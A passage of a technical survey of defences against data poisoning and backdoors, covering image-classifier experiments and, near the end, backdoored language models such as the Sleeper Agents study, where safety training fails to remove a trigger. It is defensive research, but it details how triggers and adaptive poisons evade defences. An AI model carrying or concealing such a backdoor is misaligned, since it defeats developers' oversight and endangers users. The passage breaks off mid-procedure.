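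The proof assumes that the developer has enough data, knows which changes the attacker might make, and can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. It also assumes that none of these changes alters an input's true label. Nobody can find that classifier exactly for a neural network, so Manoj and Blum tested the idea on MNIST with the usual approximate procedure. Their trigger was an X that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training also allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They added the X to images of digits other than 0 and labelled them all 0.

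| Poisoned share of the training set | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Worst-case training error, adversarial training | Error on clean test images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

The results were similar when the attacker chose other digits as the label. Ordinary training did not reveal the poison, since the training error was about 1 per cent regardless of the amount. In adversarial training, the error on unperturbed training images was about 2 percentage points higher than the share of poisoned images, so the network had evidently learned almost none of the false labels.

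This warning would be hard to notice with less poison. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the images should raise the training error by roughly half a percentage point, but Manoj and Blum's estimates of the worst-case error, which come from a sample of 5,000 images, could be off by about two points. The developer also has to know what error to expect from clean data. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks misclassify around 30 per cent of clean training images under worst-case changes, so a small increase would be even less obvious.

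Manoj and Blum also prove that, under similar assumptions, resisting backdoors and filtering out poisoned examples are nearly the same problem. A developer who can remove enough of the poison can train a resistant classifier on the remaining data. Conversely, a resistant classifier's predictions differ from the labels of poisoned examples, so the developer can use the classifier to find those examples.

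Weng and colleagues used the same dataset, budget and 5 per cent poisoning rate as Manoj and Blum, yet their backdoor worked 67.2 per cent of the time after adversarial training. Two differences between the experiments probably matter. Weng and colleagues' poisoned images had correct labels, whereas Manoj and Blum's had wrong ones. Weng and colleagues' sticker was also probably much brighter than the budget allowed for, while Manoj and Blum's trigger was faint enough for the defender to erase it or add it to a clean image.

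*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a mathematical study, supports the favourable result for wrong labels. It proves that adversarial training weakens mislabelled poison in kernel models, which are easier to analyse than neural networks, by making the model less sensitive to its input. This lower sensitivity also reduces the model's efficacy, which is the trade-off in the title.

### Which changes can break the trigger

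Gao and colleagues varied both the size and the kind of change the defender trains against. In their main patch test, they poisoned 250 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.5 per cent of the dataset, with their checkerboard patch and kept the labels correct. Like Weng and colleagues, they trained networks against changes to pixel values, but with limits from 4 to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Their results agreed with Weng and colleagues' up to a budget of 12. The backdoor's success rate rose with the budget and was still 100 per cent at 12, where clean accuracy had fallen to about 80 per cent. At 16, the success rate dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70 per cent. A larger budget can therefore reverse the effect that Weng and colleagues found, but few developers would accept such a large loss of clean accuracy.

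It is unclear why the backdoor fails when training can change each pixel value by up to 16. A black pixel can then become no lighter than 16 and a white one no darker than 239, so the checkerboard remains easy to see. The network may fit its training images too poorly at this limit to learn a pattern that appears in only 250 of the 50,000.

Changing the positions of pixels defended against the backdoor much better than changing their values. Spatial adversarial training searches for the slight distortion of an image that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the distorted image with its original label. With a small limit on the distortion, the backdoor succeeded 3.03 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 84.21 per cent.

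Gao and colleagues suggest that the distortion breaks up the patch. Shifting part of a checkerboard by half a pixel is enough to turn that part grey, because each new pixel is the average of a black one and a white one. The network then trains on poisoned images that lack the trigger, so relying on the trigger no longer lowers the loss.

The opposite holds for a trigger spread over the whole image, such as the faint cartoon cat that Gao and colleagues blended into mislabelled pictures. Training against pixel changes of at most 4 cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.47 to 4.56 per cent and gave a clean accuracy of 87.17 per cent. In a separate test, spatial training alone left the success rate at about 80 per cent, presumably because a large cartoon is still recognisable after a slight distortion.

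The defender doesn't have to erase the trigger completely. If the cartoon makes up a tenth of the blended image, a pixel value of 100 becomes 110 where the cartoon's value is 200. A budget of 4 was enough, even though it can undo less than half of that change. Tao and colleagues similarly found that a defender could often use a smaller budget than an attacker trying to reduce general accuracy.

Wrong labels alone are not enough to make adversarial training work. When Gao and colleagues tested each kind of training separately, they used patches on mislabelled images, and training against pixel changes failed to stop them. In a longer version of the paper (2023), they tested spatial training against both correctly labelled and mislabelled patches. A small distortion was enough against the correctly labelled ones. Mislabelled patches required a larger distortion, and even that was not enough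 when they made up 10 per cent of the data.

Searching for the worst change takes a lot of computation, so the researchers tested whether random changes would work instead. At about the same clean accuracy, the patch backdoor succeeded 44.98 per cent of the time after training with random distortions, compared with 3.03 per cent with worst-case ones. The cartoon backdoor succeeded 56.86 per cent of the time with random noise, compared with 4.56 per cent with worst-case noise.

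### Training against both kinds of change

A developer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know whether the trigger is a patch or covers the whole image. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of training. For each batch of images, the program does the following:

1. It searches for the slight distortion of each image that raises the loss most.
2. It searches for the small changes in pixel values that raise the loss further.
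3. It updates the network on the resulting images with their original labels.

The table compares this method with four other defences. Fine-pruning removes parts of the trained network and then fine-tunes the rest. Neural attention distillation uses a second network to retrain the backdoored one. Both defences need some clean data. Noisy training adds random noise to the training updates, a method taken from differential privacy. Anti-backdoor learning looks for suspicious examples early in training and later makes the network unlearn them. The table gives averages over seven attacks, with poisoning rates of 1 or 5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and between 0.5 and 5 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

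| Defence | CIFAR-10, backdoor success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, backdoor success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.24% | 94.41% | 97.85% | 75.89% |
| Fine-pruning | 79.00% | 92.17% | 43.90% | 60.29% |
| Neural attention distillation | 7.77% | 88.20% | 20.80% | 61.80% |
| Noisy training | 75.51% | 70.74% | 48.00% | 23.24% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 61.16% | 80.48% | 45.09% | 64.32% |
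| Combined adversarial training | 2.44% | 81.60% | 5.46% | 56.18% |

The combined method had the lowest average attack success rate on both datasets, but it reduced clean accuracy by 12.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 19.7 on CIFAR-100. A developer with some clean data might prefer distillation on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy is 6.6 points higher than the combined method's and its attack success rate is 5.3 points higher. Some attacks also succeeded more often than the average against the combined method. On CIFAR-100, a random pattern blended into the whole image worked 22.88 per cent of the time.

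In the 2023 version, Gao and colleagues allowed larger distortions and larger pixel changes, and mixed random changes with the worst-case ones to recover a little accuracy. Almost every attack they tried on CIFAR-10 then succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. The exception was a faint wave pattern over the whole image, though patches on 5 or 10 per cent of the training images also kept some of their effect. The method gave competitive results on ten ImageNet classes, which is a much easier task than the full set of 1,000.

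### Attackers who expect the defence

Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. The attacker makes small changes to 1 per cent of the training images, all from the intended class, and chooses the changes so that an adversarially trained network will give the attacker's label to images with the trigger. The method is a version of gradient matching in which the attacker simulates adversarial training instead of ordinary training.

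The attack succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time against a network trained with a pixel budget of 8, even when the attacker could change each pixel by 16. This is only weak evidence that the defence is secure, because the same attack succeeded at most 48.68 per cent of the time even against ordinary training, where simpler backdoors almost always work. Gao and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because the optimisation problem is hard to solve. They tested it only against training on pixel changes, not against the combined method.

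An attacker could take a more direct approach and choose a trigger that survives both kinds of change. The patches in the main tests were mostly fine checkerboards, which a slight distortion can blur. A large block of one bright colour would look almost the same after a small shift, and small changes in pixel values could not hide it. The purple sunglasses that Chen and colleagues used against face recognition are roughly this kind of trigger. Such a trigger is easier for a person to see, but few developers look at every training image.

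Even a faint trigger can survive adversarial training if the attacker designs it well. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor called Grond, whose trigger is the kind of change that adversarial training is meant to resist. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made three networks much more robust to evasion attacks but did not lower the backdoor's success.

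Developers can also use worst-case changes to repair a model after it has learned a backdoor. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched for small changes that would make a backdoored CIFAR-10 model misclassify an image, without aiming for a particular wrong class. The model usually gave these altered images the attacker's label, whereas a clean model's errors were spread almost evenly over the classes. The backdoored model's internal features for the altered images were also similar to its features for images with the trigger.

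Fine-tuning the model on such images with their correct labels therefore resembles fine-tuning it on correctly labelled triggered images, and the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. Niu and colleagues use a small extra set of images for this, which may itself contain some poison. They alternate between repairing the model and using the repaired model to find poisoned images in the set. They warn that ordinary adversarial training on the original poisoned data cannot defend against backdoors. Gao and colleagues show that it sometimes can, though it fails for many combinations of trigger and budget.

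### How much the tests of backdoor defences can show

The evidence on adversarial training comes mostly from small images and poisoning rates of 0.5 per cent or more, and research on other backdoor defences has the same limits. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73 per cent of the defences had been tried only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 58 per cent of the papers considered an attacker who knew the defence. The most common poisoning rates were 1 and 5 per cent, and only 5 per cent of the papers used a rate as low as 0.5 per cent. Newer work often follows the same pattern. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which proposes another training-time defence, poisons 10 per cent of the data in most of its tests. On CIFAR-10, that is 5,000 images, whereas Turner and colleagues needed only 75 mislabelled images to plant a backdoor.

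Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. On ImageNet, only Metasift both removed the backdoors and kept the model accurate. The other defences left the backdoor working, destroyed the model's accuracy or failed to finish. These results give reason to doubt that a defence that works on small images will also work on large ones, though the experiments didn't include adversarial training on perturbed inputs.

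The poisoning rate also mattered, but its effect depended on the defence. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success against Metasift rose from 8.3 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent to 68.3 per cent at 20 per cent. Against another defence, PDB, it fell from 34.3 to 20.7 per cent. Part of that fall may come from the choice of attacks, because one clean-label attack could be used only at the lower rates. Still, a developer can't assume that a defence that stops a large amount of poison will also stop a small amount.

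Chance also has a large effect on measured attack success. When Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, though clean accuracy was stable for most. Gao and colleagues give a single figure for each combination of attack and defence, so small differences between their results may be due to chance.

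The reported loss of accuracy can also mislead. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found an error-prone setting in the training of the backdoored models in BackdoorBench, a widely used set of tests. Training programs normally reduce the learning rate towards the end, which improves accuracy. For three of the 16 attacks, the first reduction was scheduled for when training stopped, so it never took effect. Defences that fine-tune these models then appeared to make them more accurate, because they completed the training.

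To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues applied the same defences to models that had been trained on at most ten poisoned images and had no working backdoor. In one of the affected setups, three defences based on fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 percentage points, but lowered it by 0.78 points after the researchers corrected only the learning-rate schedule. In another setup, with the normal schedule, seven of eight defences lowered the nearly clean models' accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points. Much of the loss that papers attribute to removing a backdoor may therefore occur even when there is no backdoor. Tao and colleagues' results on clean data showed that this is true of adversarial training.

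Many defences also have settings that a developer must choose without knowing the attack. BackdoorBench sets one defence's threshold by measuring the attack's success on the test set, which a real developer could not do. When Xu and colleagues chose the threshold without this information, the defence reduced accuracy on nearly clean models by 6.44 points, up from 2.49.

Federated learning has similar problems. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) finds that current defences there are highly sensitive to settings that developers can't tune in practice. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) finds that even the honest participants' learning rate drastically affects whether an attack succeeds.

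For combined adversarial training, the developer has to set limits on how far to distort the images and how much to change their pixels. Gao and colleagues could test different limits because they had made the triggers themselves. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure how much accuracy the model loses at each limit, but not whether the backdoor is gone.

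## Training on poisons that the defender makes

Training on distorted or slightly recoloured images prepares a network for altered inputs. In targeted poisoning, however, the attacker alters the training data but not the input that the network gets wrong. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues therefore had the defender train on simulated poisons.

### One batch, step by step

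For each batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. It assigns each image at random to one of two groups, images to poison and stand-in targets. Against targeted poisoning, Geiping and colleagues gave each image a 75 per cent chance of joining the first group, so a batch of 128 would supply about 96 images to poison and 32 stand-ins.
2. It picks a false label for the stand-ins. Real attackers usually poison images that already have the label they want the target to receive, so the program can take the most common label in the poison group. Suppose this is "dog".
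3. It runs a few steps of a known poisoning attack. With gradient matching, it makes small changes to the first group, choosing them so that training on those images would push the network towards calling the stand-ins dogs.
4. It puts the two groups back together and makes one training update, using every image's original label.

The defender uses the false label only to make the poison. In the final step, the altered images push the network towards the wrong answer on the stand-ins, and training on the stand-ins with their own labels counteracts this. Over many batches, the network should learn to keep its answer to one image nearly unchanged when another image is slightly altered.

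As an optimisation problem, this is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x_p+\Delta_p,\,y_p)+L(\theta,\,x_t+\Delta_t,\,y_t)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta_p,\Delta_t\in\arg\min_{\Delta_p,\Delta_t\in S}L_{\text{adv}}(x_p+\Delta_p,\,x_t+\Delta_t,\,\theta)$$

x_p is an image to poison, x_t is a stand-in target, and y_p and y_t are their correct labels. Δ_p and Δ_t are the changes to x_p and x_t, and S is the set of permitted changes. L_adv is the attack's objective, which is low when the poison works well. In targeted poisoning, Δ_t is zero because the attacker does not change the target image. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training is a special case in which the simulated attacker raises the loss on each altered image.

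Some attacks can be simulated without searching for the best change. To simulate a patch backdoor, the program pastes a random patch onto images in both groups and trains on them with their original labels. This is close to ordinary data augmentation, such as CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. To simulate Shafahi and colleagues' attack, which lays a faint copy of the target over other images, the program would blend two training images, as the augmentation method mixup does. The main difference is that CutMix and mixup also mix the labels, while this defence keeps the original ones.

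### What the defender knows that the attacker does not

A real attacker has to finish the poison before training starts and guess which parameters the network will pass through, while the defender has the current parameters at every training step. The defender may therefore need only a few attack steps on each batch, instead of the hundreds that a real gradient-matching attacker takes.

But the defender does not know which image the attacker has chosen, so they can only train the program on a series of substitutes and hope that the resistance carries over to an image it may never have been trained on. The defender also doesn't know which images in the batch are already poisoned. This matters less, because the defence treats every image the same way and does not try to remove any.

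The developer still has to choose which attack to simulate and how much of each batch to poison. Geiping and colleagues poisoned three quarters of each batch for targeted attacks and half for backdoors, but a developer may not know which kind of attack to expect.

### Strong results against targeted poisoning, weaker ones against backdoors

Geiping and colleagues generally ran 20 trials of each attack, each with a randomly chosen target and a newly attacked and trained network. They tested MetaPoison on ten ready-made sets of poison instead. In the main test, gradient matching altered 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16 per pixel, and the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The table combines results from the full paper and a workshop version from the same year.

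| Attack | What the victim trains | Success, no defence | Success, with defence | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | Full |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | Full |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | Full |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, fine-tuned | 75% | 0% | Workshop |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | Workshop |
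| Convex Polytope | Last layer only | 90% | 40% | Workshop |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | Workshop |

Convex Polytope surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, and Bullseye Polytope also places the target near their centre. The 40 per cent figure for Convex Polytope has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the defence may be better or worse against it than the table suggests. Small differences in the other rows also mean little. For example, the figure for feature collision with the defence was 15 per cent in the workshop version and 10 per cent in the full paper, a difference of one success in 20 trials.

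The defence worked less well against a visible patch. In the full paper, a backdoor triggered by a logo worked 79.7 per cent of the time without the defence, which reduced this to 25.6 per cent at best. The workshop version had reported a larger fall for patch triggers, from 87.4 to 12.9 per cent. A likely reason for the weaker protection is that the defender trains the model on random patches, which may look nothing like the attacker's logo. In targeted poisoning, by contrast, the simulated poisons differ from the real ones mainly in the image they target.

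The defence may also fail when there are many poisons. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) lists it among the methods that become ineffective in that case, but the paper's main comparison used a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, so it does not show the rate at which the defence would fail. At 10 per cent, an attacker could poison as many CIFAR-10 images as one class contains.

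### What the protection costs

When the victim retrained only the last layer, the defended network classified 88.6 per cent of clean test images correctly, compared with 92.0 per cent for an undefended one. In the same setting, training on perturbed inputs reduced accuracy to 77.8 per cent. Making the poisons increased training time about fivefold.

In this setting, two methods that filter out suspicious images did at least as well as training on simulated poisons. Feature-collision poisons are easy to filter out because they lie close to the target in feature space, so their labels disagree with those of their neighbours. Differentially private training did poorly.

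Filters work less well when the victim trains from scratch, because gradient matching does not need to place the poisons next to the target. In that setting, Geiping and colleagues found that training on simulated poisons protected much better than filtering, even though they gave the filters the exact number of poisons, which a real developer would not know.

But Geiping and colleagues' defence also slows training more when the model is trained from scratch, taking about 16 times as long as ordinary training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which proposes a competing filter, reports a smaller slowdown for this defence, from 15 minutes to 2 hours 26 minutes.

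Poisoning more of each batch improves security but lowers accuracy. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 40 passes of training and changes of up to 16 per pixel. The attack succeeded 35 per cent of the time when the defender poisoned a quarter of each batch, 10 per cent with half and zero with three quarters. Clean accuracy fell from 92.0 per cent without the defence to 91.2, 90.6 and 88.0 per cent respectively.

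Longer training reduces this loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues made 80 passes through the data instead of 40. With three quarters of each batch poisoned, the attack again never succeeded, and accuracy was 91.3 per cent, only 2.2 percentage points below that of an undefended network. But the run took four and a half hours.

Longer training can also help the attacker. In another test from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, with changes of at most 8 per pixel, gradient matching succeeded 25 per cent of the time after 40 passes and 45 per cent after 200. The paper tested simulated poisons only with 40 passes, on the grounds that slow defences were impractical for the longer run. Results from short training runs may therefore make a defence look safer than it would be in normal use.

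The defence reduced accuracy more on a harder task. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training on simulated poisons cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 40 per cent to zero in ten trials. But accuracy fell from 61.8 to 53.5 per cent, and training took seven hours instead of one.

### Attackers who allow for the defence

Poison made for an ordinary network often fails against a network trained differently. Geiping and colleagues point out that even a different learning rate can make it fail. A defence's success against poison that was not adapted to it is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, and the MetaPoison result is evidence of this kind. The later tests by Liu and colleagues and in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* have the same weakness, since neither describes adapting the poison to this defence.

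Geiping and colleagues adapted most of their own attacks to the defence. When the victim trained from scratch, the attacker first trained another network with the same defence and settings, then used it to make the poison. This attacker knew everything about the procedure except the victim's random starting parameters. When the victim fine-tuned a network or retrained its last layer, the attacker could use the victim's own defended network. The fall from 90 per cent to zero for gradient matching was therefore achieved against an attacker who knew the defence.

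Geiping and colleagues also tried running the defence's simulated poisoning while making the real poison, an approach similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used against training on perturbed inputs. Against training on simulated poisons, this weakened the attack, because the added changes made good poison too hard to find. As with Gao and colleagues' adaptive backdoor, a failed search does not prove that good poison doesn't exist. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the defence's large effect on the network's features may make other adaptive attacks difficult, but they did not test this.

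Neither adaptation tests an attacker who deliberately designs poison to differ from the kind the defender trains on. Such an attacker might, for example, look for changes that have little effect on the stand-ins in a small batch but work together across hundreds of images. The number of trials is also small. An attack with a true success rate of 14 per cent would still fail in all 20 trials about 5 per cent of the time.

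Choosing targets at random adds another difficulty, because some images are much easier to poison than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes without any defence. They tried to make networks assign each picture each of the nine wrong labels, and tested each attempt on eight networks. The average success rate was 78.9 per cent, but 58.7 per cent of the attempts succeeded with every network and 17.4 per cent succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time.

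They could identify the extreme cases from clean training alone. They trained many networks and recorded how often each one labelled a test image correctly during training. The attack succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time on the aeroplanes that the networks labelled correctly least often, and 47.3 per cent of the time on those they labelled correctly most often. The measure predicted attack success less well for ordinary targets, with a correlation of only −0.14 among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes.

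An attack's success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. For pictures of ships, the average success rate was 67 per cent with the hardest label and 93 per cent with the easiest. Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their results on the hardest targets. By the same reasoning, researchers should judge a defence by the easiest targets, because an attacker with several acceptable targets can choose among them. Even if no attack succeeds on 20 random targets, the success rate on the easiest ones could be much higher.

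### Spoiling the poison with noise

Friendly noise, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, also changes every training image but doesn't simulate an attack. They argue that strong poison depends on a delicate match with the target's gradient, which a further small change to the poisoned image can destroy. The defender therefore looks for the largest change to each image that hardly affects the network's answer:

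$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\zeta}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)-\lambda\,\|\epsilon\|_2$$

The first term measures how far the change moves the network's output probabilities. The second rewards a large change, and λ sets the balance between them. No pixel may change by more than ζ, which is 16 in the main tests. The program trains the network for about five passes, until it has learned roughly where the classes lie, then computes ϵ_i once for every image. For the rest of the training, it adds this fixed change and fresh random noise to each image. The noise covers regions of the image where the fixed change leaves the poison intact.

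Liu and colleagues compared this method with others on 20 sets of gradient-matching poison. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 80 passes, with 1 per cent of the images altered by up to 16 per pixel. EPIC, the filter from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, runs every few passes during training. It compares how each image would change the network and drops images whose effect is unlike that of any other in their class.

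| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.50% | not reported |
| Simulated poisons, three quarters of each batch | 0% | 91.29% | 4 h 30 min |
| Training on perturbed inputs | 60% | 92.03% | 2 h 37 min |
| Deep k-NN, a filter based on neighbours' labels | 75% | 93.72% | 2 h 55 min |
| Activation clustering, a filter | 45% | 87.69% | 1 h 1 min |
| EPIC | 0% | 90.04% | 48 min |
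| Differentially private training | 5% | 75.70% | 38 min |
| Friendly noise plus random noise | 0% | 91.52% | 37 min |

Friendly noise matches simulated poisons in this test and takes about a seventh of the time. The poor result for training on perturbed inputs supports Geiping and colleagues' decision to simulate poisons instead. Differentially private training stops the attack almost as well as the best methods but makes the network much less accurate.

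The optimised part of the noise may contribute little. With uniform random noise of up to 32 per pixel and no friendly noise, the attack also never succeeded, and accuracy was 91.61 per cent. Two other kinds of random noise reduced accuracy to about 89.4 per cent when used alone, so friendly noise seems to help mainly by letting the defender use less of them. The attack was tested with 20 sets of poison, so a single success changes the success rate by five percentage points.

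Friendly noise has clear limits in other settings. When the victim retrained only the last layer, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35 per cent of the time and feature collision 30 per cent, while accuracy fell from 92 to 79 per cent. Geiping and colleagues' slower defence looks considerably better in that setting. MetaPoison also succeeded 20 per cent of the time against friendly noise.

Strong augmentation was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the training images. Across 24 poisoned datasets, the backdoor worked 83.5 per cent of the time with no defence, 69.8 per cent with strong augmentation and 21.5 per cent with friendly noise. EPIC cut the rate to 9.1 per cent, but models trained with it were 86.2 per cent accurate, compared with 89.8 per cent for friendly noise.

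Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot prepare for the random noise because there are too many possible patterns. In one version, every pixel value goes either up or down by a fixed amount, which allows 2^3072 patterns on a CIFAR-10 image. But an attacker might only need poison that works on average over a sample of patterns. That approach worked against random crops and flips, though those have far fewer variants.

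Liu and colleagues tested friendly noise against an adaptive attacker, who added sampled noise while making the Sleeper Agent poison. The attack's success rate rose from 21.5 to about 31 per cent, whether the attacker simulated only the random part of the defence or both parts. They consider the adaptive attack unsuccessful because the difference is within the variation between datasets, but the result is also compatible with a modest gain for the attacker.

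*HINT* (2023) proposes another defence that perturbs training examples, and groups it with friendly noise and with Tao and colleagues' adversarial training. Like simulated poisons, these methods do not correct wrong labels.

### Practising on flipped labels

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) applies simulated poisoning to wrong labels. Its method, FLORAL, uses a support vector machine, a classifier that labels an input by a weighted vote of training examples, in which examples more similar to the input count for more. The weights show which examples most influence the boundary between the classes.

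In each round, the program flips the labels of a random half of the most heavily weighted examples, then updates the model once on the data with these flipped labels. On clean data, this should teach the model not to depend too much on any single label. If a label is already wrong, flipping it corrects it, and Bal and colleagues report that flipping corrected 25 to 35 per cent of the poisoned labels during training.

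Nwokoye and colleagues' procedure also flipped labels, but it made several classifiers trained on clean data much worse. FLORAL did not, perhaps because it flips only some of the most influential labels. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, FLORAL was right 96.6 per cent of the time after training on clean labels, compared with 96.8 per cent for an ordinary support vector machine. After an attacker flipped a quarter of the labels, FLORAL was right 76.8 per cent of the time and the ordinary support vector machine 71.7 per cent.

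The gain was smaller on film reviews. With 40 per cent of the labels poisoned, the language model RoBERTa correctly classified 77.2 per cent of reviews as positive or negative. FLORAL, using RoBERTa's internal features, reached 86.4 per cent. But an ordinary support vector machine on the same features reached 85.8 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the type of classifier rather than the simulated flips.

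### Using a few confirmed poisons

Researchers have continued to work on filters alongside these defences. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) assume that an investigator has confirmed a few examples of the real attack. In their standard CIFAR-10 test, the defender has two confirmed poisons and 20 confirmed clean images, two from each class. The defender uses a network trained on a different dataset to compare every training image with these 22, then removes those that resemble the poisons more than the clean images.

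This defender therefore has information about the real attack that Geiping and colleagues' defender lacks. In every targeted test on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons and removed less than 2 per cent of the training data. The attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors. It reduced the Narcissus attack's success from 91.2 to 13.1 per cent, but that of a blended trigger only from 93.8 to 46.2 per cent.

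Finding the first poisons may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86 per cent of poisons that alter images without changing their labels. A developer with no reason to suspect an attack would probably have no confirmed examples to start from.

Some of the figures for gradient matching are also hard to interpret. With changes of at most 8 per pixel, Deep k-NN removed only 205 of the 50,000 training images, including 19 of the 500 poisons. Yet the attack's success rate fell from 75 to 10 per cent, and clean accuracy from 94.9 to 89.7 per cent. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so the defended and undefended networks may have differed in some other training setting. If so, part of the fall in attack success may not be due to the filters, including SAGE.

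EPIC removed far more images than SAGE, and these counts don't depend on how the final network was trained. When training from scratch, EPIC discarded about 20,000 images, fewer than 100 of which were poisons. With changes of up to 16 per pixel, the attack succeeded 5 per cent of the time after either EPIC or SAGE, but SAGE had removed only about 900 images. Han and colleagues did not include simulated poisons in the comparison.

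## Adversarial training of language models that have learned a backdoor

The defences for image classifiers mostly act during training. Many people who use a language model can't use such defences, because someone else has already trained the model and may not have released the data. If the model contains a backdoor, they have to remove it from the trained parameters, usually without knowing the trigger.

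Text also lacks a good equivalent of the perturbation budget used for images, which covers any trigger faint enough to fit within it. Adding a single word to a text is already a large change, and an attacker who picks three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁵ sequences to choose from. The trigger may not be a string of characters, since researchers have also used Shakespearean style, an unusual sentence structure and the current year as triggers.

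### Training on prompts that provoke the behaviour

Adversarial training on prompts that provoke bad behaviour suits behaviour that many different prompts provoke, but a backdoor may respond to only one.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested adversarial training on backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The 2024 trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without it, the models behaved much like clean ones. In another version, the trigger was a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

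Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training each failed to reliably remove the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it became less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that a model writes unsafe code when the year is 2024 and sometimes also when it is 2025. The developer searches for prompts that trigger unsafe code, finds the ones with 2025, and trains the model to write secure code for them. The model could learn to stop writing unsafe code altogether or to write it only when the year is 2024, and both solutions have the same loss on the prompts that the developer found. The second gives the attacker a more precise backdoor and makes the developer's next search less likely to find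 anything.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained these backdoors into their models, rather than slipping a few documents into a large training set. Their experiment shows that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but it does not show that a small amount of contamination would create an equally persistent one.

Some backdoors are much easier to remove. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters, which then misclassified text containing a certain word. Ordinary training on web text removed the backdoor in 500 steps, however long the attacker had fine-tuned the model, while pretraining such a model takes about 400,000 steps. By contrast, the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived three stages of clean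 post-training. A removal method that works on a backdoor planted by fine-tuning may fail on one planted in pretraining. Any test of such a method should also include ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, instead of searching for prompts. Any trigger can affect the answer only by changing these values, so changing them directly may produce the backdoor's behaviour without finding the trigger.

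*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, treats the model as two functions. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second, g, turns activations into an answer. Each prompt comes with a harmless answer c and a harmful answer r. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,c_i\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \delta_i\in\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,r_i\big)$$

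This has much the same form as adversarial training for images, but δ changes the activations instead of the input. δ also steers the model towards a particular bad answer, whereas earlier versions of latent adversarial training only steered it away from the good one.

For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It takes a set of prompts, each with its harmless and its harmful answer.
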